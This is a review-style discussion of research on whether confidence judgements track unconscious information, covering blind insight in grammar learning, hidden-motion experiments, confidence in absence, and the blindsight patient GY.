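The results largely fitted the model. In the first experiment, with 80 people, a string's objective similarity to the training strings predicted how familiar it felt. Familiarity predicted people's answers, including those they called guesses. People were more confident about strings that felt especially familiar or unfamiliar. In a second experiment, people used differences in familiarity before they became confident in them.

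This is the signal detection account again, with familiarity as the internal evidence. It shows that a link between confidence and accuracy does not prove that a person is conscious of the structure they have learned, so inference (b) fails if "the information" means the rules or fragments.

But people are often conscious of the feeling of familiarity. In the third experiment, participants knowingly used it to choose their answers, even some they called guesses, although it sometimes seemed to influence them without their awareness. A defender of inference (b) can therefore reply that confidence tracked a conscious feeling, whatever caused that feeling.

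### Blind insight

If answers and confidence both depended on a single signal, such as familiarity, people whose answers were at chance could not tell which ones were right. Scott and colleagues looked for people at chance who could tell, as some participants in the speeded digit task appeared to. They called this pattern "blind insight", the reverse of blindsight, because these people would have some insight into which answers were right despite answering no better than chance.

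The researchers pooled all the standard grammar-learning data their laboratory had collected in five years, from eight experiments with 450 student volunteers. Each volunteer memorised 15 or 16 strings, each shown three times for five seconds. The test contained 60 or 64 new strings, half from the grammar the volunteer had studied and half from another. For each string, volunteers rated its familiarity, said whether it was grammatical, rated their confidence from 50 to 100 and gave the basis for their answer, without time pressure. The researchers treated a confidence rating of 50 as a guess and anything higher as confident.

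The next step was to find people who had learned nothing useful. This is hard because every score is partly luck, so a group of low scorers will include people who know something but were unlucky. When these people are tested again, they are usually less unlucky and their scores rise towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, shows how selecting people for low measured awareness can mislead researchers. He simulated 200 people whose scores on an awareness test and a performance test depended on the same underlying knowledge, plus separate random noise. Average performance was 101, where 0 meant no effect. The simulated people who scored zero or less on the awareness test still averaged 64 on the performance test. The simulation contained no separate unconscious knowledge, so a researcher who took this for performance without awareness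 would be wrong.

Scott and colleagues guarded against the problem by selecting people based on their early answers and analysing their later ones. They first selected people whose d′ was zero or below in the first half of the test. These people's average d′ in the second half was 0.20, reliably above zero, so some of them evidently knew something. The researchers then selected on the first three quarters instead, and average d′ in the last quarter was −0.06, close to chance.

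The final analysis included 33 people who scored at or below chance and 165 who scored above it. It excluded more than half of the original 450 because the calculation required each person to have at least one confident correct answer, one confident error, one correct guess and one wrong guess in the last quarter.

The main measure was a score calculated by applying the d′ formula to confidence ratings, and the choice of thresholds can distort it. The score averaged 0.23 in the 33 people at chance, significantly above zero (p = 0.028), and was about the same in the 165 others. Two other measures gave consistent results. Meta-d′ averaged 1.10 in the group at chance and 0.72 in the other group. The people at chance were right 9 percentage points more often when confident than when guessing, and the others were right 8 points more often.

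These averages are imprecise. The last quarter of the test had only 15 or 16 strings, so the result comes from about 500 answers. The standard error of the meta-d′ figure was 0.43, and Rahnev found that scores for individuals were unreliable even with 50 trials.

### Guesses that were worse than chance

Confident answers were right 50 per cent of the time, which is chance level, and guesses were right only 42 per cent of the time. Confidence was therefore no sign that an answer was correct, but a guess was probably wrong. If these people had reversed all their guesses, they would have got 58 per cent of them right. "Knowing when you are right" is a misleading description of these results.

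No simple model with one signal predicts this result. If the signal carried no information, both guesses and confident answers would be right half the time. If it were systematically misleading, the strongest signals would mislead people most, so confident answers would be less accurate than guesses. The volunteers' confident answers were more accurate than their guesses.

Scott and colleagues conclude that confidence judgements must use information that the choice itself doesn't, or use the same information in a substantially different way. They suggest that people might monitor their errors implicitly, so that a wrong answer lowers their confidence even though the information that reveals the error wasn't available when they chose.

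However, guesses made up roughly 43 per cent of the answers. If they were right 42 per cent of the time and the other answers were right 50 per cent of the time, overall accuracy would be about 47 per cent, not 50. The averages may hide differences between people, and the 95 per cent interval for d′ in this group, from −0.29 to 0.18, easily allows for 47 per cent accuracy. But if people performed at chance and merely sensed some of their errors, they should have been right more than half the time when confident. Either the group was slightly below chance in the last quarter, or one of the two percentages is wrong.

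### Could an ordinary explanation work?

Scott and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the below-chance guesses. One was that people sometimes pressed the wrong key by accident, noticed the slip and reported no confidence. That would push guesses below chance only if the answers people entered as intended were above chance by at least as much. With guesses at 42 per cent, confident answers should have been at 58 per cent or higher, but they were not.

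Unequal scatter in the signal did not seem to be enough either. The researchers simulated 1,000 experiments in which people had no sensitivity and the signal varied more for grammatical strings than for ungrammatical ones, by as much as was plausible given the familiarity ratings. Only 1 per cent produced a confidence score as high as 0.23.

People might also apply their criterion inconsistently, demanding more familiarity for one string than for the next. This would hide real knowledge by making their answers look random. The researchers simulated people with a true d′ of 0.46 whose criterion varied from string to string. Measured d′ fell to 0.26 on average, but it was zero or lower in only 2 of 1,000 simulated experiments.

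That simulation covers a person who keeps changing how familiar a string must be for her to accept it, but not one who keeps changing which hunch she follows. Suppose she has one useless hunch and one that misleads her because it relies on letter pairs that are more common in the wrong grammar. If she trusts the misleading hunch less, her guesses will fall below chance and her confident answers will stay at chance. Selecting people for low scores would favour learners like her. The simplest model would still be wrong, because she uses more than one source of information, but she wouldn't have to detect any of her own errors.

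The reply about late evidence is harder to dismiss than Scott and colleagues suggest. They point out that people could take as long as they liked, so they had no obvious reason to answer before making up their minds. They also cite an earlier experiment in which confidence tracked accuracy slightly less well when people rated it after answering than when they gave the answer and rating together. That difference was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, so waiting could have improved the tracking by as much as 0.23. A direct comparison of the two results only just reached significance on a one-tailed test.

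Some remaining sensitivity might explain the group's confidence score of 0.23. An ideal self-evaluator with a d′ of 0.18, the top of the group's interval, would score about 0.10 if she guessed as often as they did. That value falls within the 95 per cent interval around the observed score, which runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.43. However, this explanation requires the group's true sensitivity to be higher than estimated and its true confidence score to be lower. If it were correct and the criterion were unbiased, guesses should also be slightly above chance.

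Scott and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about five times as likely if the group had no sensitivity as if it had about as much as the successful learners, which supports the view that the group as a whole performed at chance. In *Avoiding pitfalls*, Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021) propose using Bayes factors to classify participants, so that a person counts as lacking knowledge only if there is positive evidence that she lacks it. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* goes further and urges researchers to replace selective analysis with methods that could persuade committed sceptics.

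The artefacts that Scott and colleagues simulated are unlikely to explain the result, but a p-value of 0.028 from 33 people is weak grounds for revising theories of confidence. Blind insight would be more convincing if a new study replicated it with a selection rule fixed in advance and several hundred test strings per person.

### Models with two signals

A model that allows blind insight is easy to build. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, one signal determines the answer and a second, partly independent signal informs the confidence judgement. The person uses the second signal and the answer she gave to work out how likely that answer is to be correct, much as she would judge somebody else's answer.

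Suppose the first signal is pure noise and the second has a d′ of 0.2. Her answers will be at chance, but she will be right 54 per cent of the time when the second signal agrees with her answer and 46 per cent when it disagrees. A better second signal would widen the gap. These two percentages are equally far from 50, unlike the 50 and 42 per cent that Scott and colleagues found. The model therefore allows for blind insight but does not fully match the data.

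In the digit task, the second signal could have arrived after a rushed answer. But the letter-string task had no time limit, so it is unclear why people wouldn't use the better signal for the answer itself. Scott and colleagues describe a computer model with separate networks for decisions and confidence. The model showed something like blind insight, but only briefly during training.

The researchers suggest that expectations might influence the two judgements differently. Neurobanter's *I just dropped in (to see what condition my condition was in)*, a blog post by a member of the team, raises the further possibility that judging one's own decisions helps to create conscious experience. When a reader asks why the finding should support this, the reply calls it the "highly speculative bit". The experiments give no particular reason to believe it, because all the strings were visible and the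 analysis did not examine whether people were conscious of whatever lowered their confidence.

### Learning from hidden brain states

In grammar learning, a participant could in principle discover the rules by studying the strings. *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence* (Cortese, Lau and Kawato, 2020) describes a task in which the correct choice depended on patterns in participants' own brain activity, which nobody can observe by introspection.

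Eighteen people lying in a brain scanner first judged whether dots were moving left or right. A computer program learned to identify the direction of motion from each person's brain activity, using the visual cortex in nine people and the prefrontal cortex in the other nine. It was right about 70 per cent of the time in the visual cortex group and 66 per cent in the prefrontal group.

A week later, the same people began a gambling task. In the first two sessions, the dots moved at random. On each trial, the program assigned a label, "left" or "right", to brain activity from just before the dots appeared. This hidden label determined which of two options, A or B, was the better bet. The better option had an 80 per cent chance of paying 30 yen, and the other a 20 per cent chance. After watching the dots, people reported a direction, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 4 and then chose an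 option. They knew only that they should try to win as much as possible.

Participants chose the better option 52 per cent of the time in the first session, which was not reliably above chance, and 54 per cent in the second, which was. The improvement between the two sessions was not significant. In a third session, the dots gradually began to move in the direction of the hidden label. Sixteen of the 18 participants then worked out the rule, and the success rate rose to 71 per cent.

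An advantage of four percentage points is small enough that a simple strategy might explain it. Repeating an option that had just paid and switching after a loss would have earned less than people did in the second session. People might instead have learned only which option paid more often overall, since one label was usually more common than the other. But for 14 of the 18 people, a learning model that took account of the hidden label, with some errors, fitted their choices in that session better than a model that ignored it.

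Confidence was linked to this learning in several ways. People whose confidence had tracked their accuracy better a week earlier, as measured by meta-d′, tended to have a higher minimum success rate over the first two sessions (correlation 0.56). In the second session, the rate of better choices rose by nearly five percentage points with each step up the four-point confidence scale. Confidence and choices were not reliably linked in the first session. Confidence was also higher when brain activity fell more clearly on one side of the program's boundary between "left" and "right". The link between confidence and choices did not appear when new volunteers received the original experiment's trial sequences, which had no connection to their own brain activity.

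Before choosing an option, people rated their confidence in the direction of dots that had no direction. The ratings predicted whether the next choice would be a good one, but nobody asked them to evaluate that choice. This is quite different from how researchers usually test for unconscious metacognition.

Cortese and colleagues rely on three observations about what people knew. Questionnaires after the experiment indicated that people had not known the winning strategy in the first two sessions. They also did not know that their brain activity was controlling the rewards, and the directions they reported matched the hidden label no better than chance.

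The second point matters least, because a person can have a conscious hunch about which option to choose without knowing that a scanner is involved. Brain activity before the dots appeared might have affected what people then saw, so that random dots seemed to drift left after a "left" pattern. People could then have consciously learned to bet on one option when the dots seemed to go left. Their reports of the direction were at chance, which counts against this explanation, and their choices were about 2.6 percentage points better than those reports. But people who reported the direction more accurately also tended to choose better, although this trend was not significant. People may also have left hunches they did not trust out of the questionnaires, which is a common weakness of verbal reports.

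Cortese and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, so confidence might help people find the hidden pattern, or it might rise because they have begun to find it. Experimenters could test whether confidence affects how well people learn by raising or lowering it during the gambling task, with the brain-scan training that Cortese and others used in 2016.

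## Does unconscious information usually leave confidence unchanged?

In the letter-string experiments, people whose answers were no better than chance seemed to have some sense of which of those answers were wrong. By contrast, other researchers have reported that information people are unaware of improves their decisions without making them more confident. If that is the usual pattern, unconscious information seldom affects confidence, and inference (b) is reasonable even if it sometimes fails.

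### Hidden motion and visible motion

The clearest report of this kind is *Unconscious information changes decision accuracy but not confidence*, by Alexandra Vlassova, Chris Donkin and Joel Pearson, which Medical Xpress (2014) summarised for general readers. People decided which way a cloud of grey dots was drifting. For part of the trial, one eye was shown the grey dots while coloured moving dots shown to the other eye kept them out of awareness. For another part, people could see the grey dots.

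The suppressed motion still influenced their answers, whether it came before or after the visible motion, and could raise or lower accuracy. When it raised accuracy, confidence did not rise to match, and Vlassova and colleagues concluded that people have poor metacognition for unconscious evidence.

They explained the accuracy results with a diffusion model, which adds up noisy evidence over time, as Zylberberg's model of volatile motion does. In the version that fitted the data, suppression reduced the average evidence at each moment and the noise without eliminating either. The model explains how hidden motion can improve accuracy, but not why confidence didn't change. If confidence depended on the same total, as in Zylberberg's model, hidden motion that improved accuracy should also have raised confidence a little.

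Hidden motion improved accuracy only when people could also see some motion. This is some evidence that they were unaware of the hidden motion, because people who could see the suppressed dots could have used them alone. But if people simply kept a running total of the evidence, hidden motion should also help on its own. Suppose hidden motion moves the average evidence from 0.5 to 0.6, with a standard deviation of 1, raising accuracy from 69 to 73 per cent. Without visible motion, it should move the average from 0 to 0.1 and raise accuracy from 50 to 54 per cent, a slightly larger gain. People may have caught faint glimpses of the suppressed dots and been able to use them only when the visible dots had shown them what to look for.

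The restriction does not hold for every kind of stimulus. In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) had 40 Polish speakers read unfinished sentences such as "Edward is", each followed by a masked word such as "stupid" or "clever". Participants then said whether they would advise a friend to hire him. Nothing visible favoured either answer, but they gave the one that fitted the masked word 58 per cent of the time. This fell to 54 per cent when they had to combine the word with a story they had read, and was not reliably above chance when they also had to draw an inference. They answered on a slider from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", but it was meant to make answering comfortable, not to measure confidence.

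### Would a small gain have shown up in confidence?

Unchanged average confidence is informative only if the experiment could have detected the expected change. The earlier observer had a d′ of 1 and a confidence threshold of 1. If hidden motion raises her d′ to 1.2, and all the extra evidence is also available to her confidence, her accuracy rises from 69 to 73 per cent, but the share of trials on which she is confident rises only from 38 to 40 per cent.

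With 20 such observers and 200 trials per condition, an experiment would detect the gain in accuracy roughly nine times out of ten. It would detect the rise in confidence only a little more than half the time, or about three-quarters of the time if the observers used a fine confidence scale. Real people also differ, which makes both changes harder to detect. So an experiment can easily find a gain in accuracy but no rise in confidence, even when nothing has stopped the information from affecting confidence.

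A fairer test compares hidden evidence with visible evidence that affects the answers equally. De Lange, van Gaal and colleagues (2011) came close to this in *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*. People combined evidence from a series of arrows, which masking made either easy or hard to see. Stronger evidence made people more confident when the arrows were clearly visible, but made little difference to their confidence when the arrows were poorly visible. The direct effect of the arrows on responses was the same at both levels of visibility.

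This supports Vlassova's conclusion better than unchanged average confidence in one condition would, but it has two limits. People may still have seen the poorly visible arrows, so the comparison is between more and less awareness. An arrow can also prepare the hand on the side it points to without changing the person's estimate of which way most of the arrows pointed. If this caused some of the effect on responses, there was less evidence for confidence to track than the responses suggest.

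Equal average confidence across conditions would also not be enough to support inference (a), because people could still be more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones within each condition.

### Repeating the experiment

Rahnev cautions that findings like the hidden-motion result mostly rest on one or a few papers. In *Does Unconscious Information Improve Perceptual Decision-making?*, Matsumiya and Arai (2024) followed the earlier protocol but hid the motion with continuous flash suppression. Hidden motion in the first few hundred milliseconds improved neither accuracy nor confidence. They suspect that earlier experiments failed to keep the motion out of awareness.

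If they are right, the original gain in accuracy came from motion that people partly saw, so the unchanged confidence isn't evidence about unconscious information. But their own result can't show whether confidence tracks such information either, because there was no gain in accuracy for confidence to track. Flash suppression may have removed the information, since it can impair discrimination as well as awareness. Knotts and colleagues (2018) found that it impaired both about as much as ordinary masking did.

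Donkin and Pearson later co-authored a study, *Measuring Intuition* (2016), that found the opposite result for confidence. People again judged visible motion, but the hidden stimuli were now emotional images. When the emotional content of the images predicted the direction of motion, people became more accurate, faster and more confident.

The difference may be that an emotional image can change a person's heart rate or make her sweat, which she may notice as a vague feeling without knowing its cause. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 29 volunteers judged the direction of moving dots, sometimes after a disgusted face was shown too briefly for them to see. The faces raised their heart rate and widened their pupils. Noisier motion normally made the volunteers less confident, but the hidden faces counteracted that effect.

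Those faces gave no information about the direction of the dots, so they could change people's confidence without helping them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The experiment is therefore not a case of unconscious metacognition, but it does rule out the simplest version of the rule, that nothing unconscious can affect confidence.

### Judging that nothing was there

A second line of evidence comes from tasks in which people say whether a stimulus was present. A person who answers "no" is either correctly rejecting a blank or missing a target. If neither event feels like anything and confidence can use only conscious information, her confidence should be the same in both cases, however much of the target her visual system registered. Consistent with this, people tend to be poor at judging whether their "no" answers are correct.

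Ryota Kanai, Vincent Walsh and Chia-huei Tseng tested the idea in 2010 by making people miss targets in six ways, as Kellij and colleagues recount in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*. Confidence did not distinguish missed targets from absent ones when the experimenters lowered the contrast, masked the target or used flash suppression. It did distinguish them when people missed targets because they were busy with a second task, did not know where to look, or had just noticed another target in a rapid stream (the attentional blink).

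In the attentional cases, people were less sure of a "no" answer when they had missed the target. They could do this without any trace of the target by keeping track of their own attention, so the result may not show unconscious metacognition, as it first appears to.

Suppose someone's attention lapses on half the trials and she knows when it does. She detects 90 per cent of the targets when she is attending and 30 per cent when she isn't, and she never reports a target on a blank trial. If she is confident in a "no" only when she was attending, she will be confident in half of her correct rejections but in only one in eight of her misses. The area under the type 2 curve for her "no" answers is 0.69, well above chance, even though her confidence reflects only her knowledge of when she was likely to miss a target.

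### When targets vary more than blanks

Kellij and colleagues suggest that much of the poor evaluation of "no" answers arises because the evidence varies by different amounts on trials with and without a target. The poor evaluation may therefore have nothing to do with consciousness.

The effect can be large. Suppose that blanks produce evidence with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the observer says "yes" above 0.5. Targets can average 1 with the same scatter, or 1.25 with a scatter of 1.5. Her hits and false alarms are identical in the two cases. If she rates her confidence by distance from the criterion, her self-evaluation is not:

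| | Equal scatter | Targets vary 1.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 69% | 69% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 31% | 31% |
| **Type 2 area, "yes" answers** | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| **Type 2 area, "no" answers** | 0.66 | 0.54 |

With the wider scatter, some targets produce evidence far below the criterion, where even blanks rarely fall, and the observer says "no" to them with high confidence. She then appears almost unable to tell which of her "no" answers are correct, although she uses the same evidence and the same rule throughout.

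Kellij and colleagues tested the account by comparing the attentional blink with phase scrambling, which breaks up a picture until it is hard to recognise. Thirty-five students watched rapid streams of grey pictures containing two blue ones. They said whether the first blue picture showed an animal, then whether the second did and how sure they were. In the blink condition, the second picture was intact but came only 250 milliseconds after the first. In the scrambling condition, it came after 850 milliseconds, and the experimenters scrambled it enough to match accuracy between the conditions (70.0 per cent with the blink and 69.3 per cent with scrambling).

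As Kanai's results would suggest, students evaluated their "no" answers better in the blink condition. Modelling indicated that evidence from scrambled animals varied more than evidence from intact ones, by enough to explain the difference. This unequal variation may also explain why Meuwese and colleagues found in 2014 that people evaluate their answers less well when they detect an animal than when they categorise it. Categorising doesn't require people to judge whether something is present or absent, so there is less reason to expect the evidence to vary unequally.

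The experimental difference is fragile (p = 0.046). Wider scatter should ordinarily also improve the evaluation of "yes" answers, as it does in the table, but in the experiment the two conditions did not differ reliably on those answers. The scatter is also hard to measure independently, because researchers estimate it from the confidence ratings it is meant to explain. In Maniscalco and Lau's simulations, unequal scatter and unequal self-evaluation could each be mistaken for the other, and the same problem applies here.

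### What one would have seen

Matan Mazor and colleagues start from a different fact about absence, which is that a blank screen gives no positive evidence that it is blank. To be sure that no stimulus was there, a person has to think that she would have seen one if it had been. Mazor calls this counterfactual visibility.

In earlier work by Schipper and Mazor's group, partly covering a stimulus made people less confident both that it was present and that it was absent. Mazor proposed that covering reduced the evidence when the stimulus was there, and made people suspect they had missed it when it wasn't. But covering a stimulus changes both how visible it is and how visible people believe it would be. To separate the two, Schipper and Mazor (2025), in *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, needed a case in which people were wrong about how visible a stimulus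 would be.

In one experiment, people looked for an A or an S in flickering visual noise. The displays were large or small but had the same number of pixels. The 214 people in the main analysis detected letters better in the small displays, with a d′ of 3.05 against 2.88. But when asked afterwards, 92 participants said small letters had been harder to detect, 38 said large ones had been, and 85 saw no difference.

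When people correctly reported a letter, they were more confident with small displays (0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.80 with large ones), which matched what they could actually see. When they correctly reported that there was no letter, they were more confident with large displays (0.78 against 0.76), which matched what most of those who saw a difference believed. People who benefited more from small displays also showed a larger boost in confidence when they correctly reported a letter, but there was no such relation when they correctly reported that there was none.

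In a second experiment, 138 people saw an empty frame the size of the coming display and rated their confidence before any stimulus appeared. They, too, were more confident about larger displays, so they evidently brought the belief to the task. But the belief could be corrected, since the effect of size on confidence in absence shrank over about 15 minutes in the first experiment, which gave feedback.

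The behavioural effects are small, but they are stronger evidence than the accompanying computer model, which fits imperfectly. Schipper and Mazor fitted the model to people's answers and response times, without using their confidence, to estimate how each person believed size affected visibility. These estimates correlated only weakly (−0.17) with the effect of size on confidence in absence. On average, they also implied that people thought large letters were very slightly less visible, contrary to what people said, so the model predicted the wrong direction for the effect on confidence in absence.

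If confidence in absence depends largely on such beliefs, it makes sense that people are poor at evaluating their "no" answers. A belief that small letters are hard to see lowers confidence on every small display that seems empty, whether or not it contains a letter, so it can't help people tell misses from correct rejections among displays of the same size. A belief that changes from trial to trial, such as "I wasn't paying attention just then", can help, which would explain why Kanai's attentional tasks were the exception.

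Something similar may have happened with the hidden dots. If people judged their chances of being right by how clearly and for how long they saw the visible motion, hidden motion would have improved their answers without making them more confident. The result would then show which cues people rely on when they rate their confidence, but not that hidden information can't affect those ratings. People might use it if the other cues were less convenient or if the task forced them to.

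The masked-digit experiments suggest that unconscious information can leave confidence unchanged, because people's judgements tracked their accuracy only after the instructions changed. A general rule that metacognition is insensitive to unconscious information therefore has little support. The evidence for it includes one disputed result with hidden motion, a comparison between clear and faint arrows, and an asymmetry about absence that scatter and beliefs can explain. Researchers have also drawn the rule from the bets of a patient with blindsight, but his accuracy on unseen targets was far above chance, whereas the effects at issue here are only a few extra points of accuracy. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that people's confidence often doesn't reflect the gain in accuracy they get from information they didn't notice.

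## What does blindsight show about confidence?

People with blindsight can be right about most of the targets they deny seeing. If they are no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, a lack of information is unlikely to be the reason.

Blindsight can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that normally passes visual signals on to other visual areas. Damage on one side leaves a person clinically blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Some of these patients still do much better than chance when experimenters ask them to guess about things in the blind half. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes several routes from the eye that bypass the damaged area and could make such accurate guesses possible.

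Researchers have studied GY more than any other blindsight patient. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), recounts that GY lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. GY said, "I've lost all the vision to my right," and recalled walking into lamp-posts as a boy. Yet he can distinguish directions of movement, and even emotional expressions on faces, in the part of the visual field where he says he is blind.

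### Betting on unseen targets

In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey introduced post-decision wagering, in which a person answers a question and then bets money on being right. They wanted to measure awareness without asking people about it. *Post-decision wagering*, an overview of the method, explains that asking is a problem because people seem more aware when they choose from a list of answers than when they reply in their own words.

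GY judged whether a target had appeared in his blind field and staked one or two units on his answer, winning the stake if he was right and losing it if he was wrong. He was right 70 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent of his bets were optimal. Persaud and colleagues concluded that he was not aware that his decisions were correct. They used a version of inference (a), with bets in place of confidence ratings.

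Critics soon pointed out that the best strategy in this game requires no self-knowledge. Someone who is right on 70 trials out of 100 will gain 80 units by always staking two and only 40 by always staking one. She should always stake two, even if she has no idea which answers are right. We therefore cannot infer from GY's poor betting whether he could evaluate his answers, and we could not have inferred it from perfect betting either.

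He may also have disliked losing. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010) examines how loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, affects wagers as a measure of awareness. Suppose the earlier observer with a d′ of 1 uses all her evidence when she bets. If a loss matters to her twice as much as an equal gain, she should stake two units only when her answer is at least two-thirds likely to be right, which happens on 54 per cent of trials. If a loss matters three times as much, she should stake two units on only 33 per cent of trials.

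Loss aversion can therefore explain timid betting, but it would not stop bets from tracking accuracy. In the milder case, this observer would be right on 78 per cent of her large bets and 58 per cent of her small ones. Whether GY's bets showed this kind of difference depends on the statistical analysis. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) argues that the test Persaud and colleagues used could not deal with bets that were only partly independent of accuracy.

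Seth (2008) raises a more basic objection in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*. A bet expresses what a person thinks about her decision, so it does not directly measure whether she had a sensory experience.

### Equal accuracy in both fields

Persaud and other colleagues tested GY again in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight* (2011). They showed low-contrast stimuli in his normal field and high-contrast ones in his blind field, so that he discriminated them equally well in both. Michel and Lau report in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021) that GY said he was aware of the stimulus on 43 per cent of trials in the normal field and 3 per cent in the blind field.

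GY placed high bets just as often in his blind field as in his sighted field, but his bets matched his accuracy less well in the blind field. Michel and Lau take the equal rate of high bets as a reply to the objection from loss aversion. If GY had been more afraid of losing when he saw nothing, he would have placed fewer high bets in the blind field.

The reply works for this experiment. Suppose he had been right on 70 of 100 trials in each field and had placed 50 high bets in each. If he had won 40 of the high bets in the normal field and 36 in the blind field, a general reluctance to bet could not explain the difference, because he would have been equally accurate and equally willing to bet in both.

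The cause of the difference is harder to identify. Phillips notes that Maniscalco and Lau listed four possible reasons for poor self-evaluation in healthy people, only one of which involves unconscious information. The others, such as evidence fading after the decision, could have affected GY's blind field more than his normal one, whether or not he was conscious of the stimuli.

GY's bets about stimuli in his blind field also seem to have tracked his accuracy better than chance. Maniscalco and Lau therefore suggested that awareness and metacognitive sensitivity can dissociate. But someone who accepts inference (b) could take the same bets as a sign that GY was conscious of the stimuli. The experiment can't show which conclusion is right, because the two sides assume different things about whether GY's denials of awareness are accurate.

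Robert Kentridge and Charles Heywood had already used GY's case in 2000 to argue that metacognition doesn't require awareness, though they were interested in how people regulate their own mental processes rather than in confidence. In earlier experiments, a cue flashed in GY's blind field could indicate that a target was likely to appear elsewhere in that field. A sudden flash automatically draws attention to its own location, but GY could use the cue to attend to the target's likely location, even when he reported no awareness of the cue. Kentridge and Heywood reasoned that replacing an automatic response with a more useful one involves correcting errors and choosing between strategies, which are metacognitive processes.

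If GY's reports were accurate, unseen cues can influence how a person directs attention. But directing attention to the right place is different from judging whether a particular answer was right, so the argument supports unconscious regulation more than unconscious confidence.

### A criterion from before the injury

In *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition*, Ko and Lau (2012) try to give a single explanation for the patients' reports and their poor self-evaluation. They start from four findings. Patients use an unusually strict criterion for reporting a target and have low confidence when discriminating between stimuli. Their confidence also predicts their accuracy poorly from trial to trial, and they detect targets less well than their forced choices would suggest.

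Ko and Lau propose that after the injury, the brain fails to learn how strong its own visual responses are, which they count as a failure of metacognition. A patient could therefore still be using a criterion that suited the stronger signals he had before.

Suppose, for example, that blanks produce evidence with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the injury reduces the average for targets from 4.73 to 1. In a yes-or-no task, the patient says whether a target appeared. In a forced choice, a target appears in one of two intervals, and he picks the interval with more evidence.

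| | Before the injury | After it, with the old criterion | After it, with a new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion for saying "yes"** | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0.50 |
| **"Yes" to targets** | 99% | 9% | 69% |
| **"Yes" to blanks** | 1% | 1% | 31% |
| **Correct in the yes-or-no task** | 99% | 54% | 69% |
| **Correct in the forced choice** | over 99% | 76% | 76% |

With the old criterion, the patient denies nearly every target but picks the right interval three times out of four. His criterion is 1.87 standard deviations above the unbiased one, a figure chosen to match GY's. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), found that GY's criterion was about 1.87 in a yes-or-no task and close to zero in a forced-choice task, a significant difference.

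A strict, fixed criterion would explain why patients deny seeing targets, and similarly strict thresholds could explain why their confidence is low. Fixed criteria would not explain the other two findings, but a criterion that varied from trial to trial could. If the patient's criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, his apparent d′ in the yes-or-no task would drop from 1 to 0.71, but his forced choices would be unaffected. Varying confidence thresholds would likewise weaken the link between confidence and accuracy.

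Ko and Lau's simulations reproduced the general pattern. Phillips objects that they have not justified their model's learning rule, and that the results may depend on how they handled cases where the criterion became infinite or undefined. GY's bets in 2011 were also as high in the blind field as in the normal one, which fits poorly with the finding of low confidence. After years of testing, he may have known that he generally did well in the blind field without knowing which answers were right.

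If the model is correct, the same cause produces both the denial of seeing and the poor self-evaluation in blindsight. Unconscious information might still inform confidence in people whose brains have adjusted to the strength of their signals.

### Strange vision or no vision?

Phillips argues that people with blindsight consciously see the stimuli they respond to, but their vision is so poor and unlike ordinary sight that they are reluctant to call it seeing. If so, their accurate guesses do not come from unconscious perception.

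His best evidence is that patients' reports depend on what they are asked. In 2001 Stoerig and Barth flashed bright spots in GY's blind field and told GY to press a key when he saw something. He pressed it for almost none of them, except some near the centre of his vision and along the line dividing the two fields. When they told him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded to the same spots across large parts of the blind field.

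Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz got a similar result in 1997 by telling GY where flashing black circles would appear. At two of the locations, he was right on 98 and 97 per cent of trials and reported awareness on 65 and 62 per cent. In another experiment, with faint stimuli, he said that his awareness score ought to be "minus one or minus two". Phillips points out that there are no degrees of complete unawareness, so some of what GY called unawareness was probably very dim awareness.

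Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, but they think this awareness often doesn't explain the patients' answers. A patient might know that something appeared, perhaps from learned associations with her own eye movements, without consciously seeing which way it was tilted. They discuss a patient, SL, who answered questions about features such as colour and orientation. Phillips cites her because she did no better than chance when she reported no experience at all. But she was at chance in four of the five tasks, even though she reported awareness more than half the time.

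SL's results therefore support Phillips less than he suggests, because awareness that doesn't help someone identify a feature is unlikely to be awareness of that feature.

However, a vague awareness could sometimes be enough to guess a colour. An early patient, DB, said "green" when he had a stronger feeling that something was there and "red" when he felt that nothing was. GY reported a stronger feeling for red than for green. When Alexander and Cowey asked GY in 2010 to tell red from blue, he was right 92 per cent of the time, but 48 per cent of the time if he kept his eyes closed until the colour had appeared. They concluded that he was detecting how much an event stood out rather than its colour.

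A patient could feel only that one flash was more striking than another, learn which answer went with the stronger feeling, and choose correctly without experiencing colour. This explanation is less plausible when two stimuli stand out equally, such as lines tilted left and right by the same amount.

### Two places for a criterion

Michel and Lau's main objection concerns the idea of caution. They distinguish a response criterion, which determines what a person says, from a perceptual criterion, the level of brain activity needed for any experience at all. Cells that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, but people don't have faint experiences of elephants as a result, presumably because this activity falls below the perceptual criterion.

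After an injury, visual activity might fall below the perceptual criterion and still be strong enough to guide a guess. The patient would then be right to say that he saw nothing. The table above would fit his answers equally well, because a strict criterion in signal detection theory could belong to either a person's experience or his reports.

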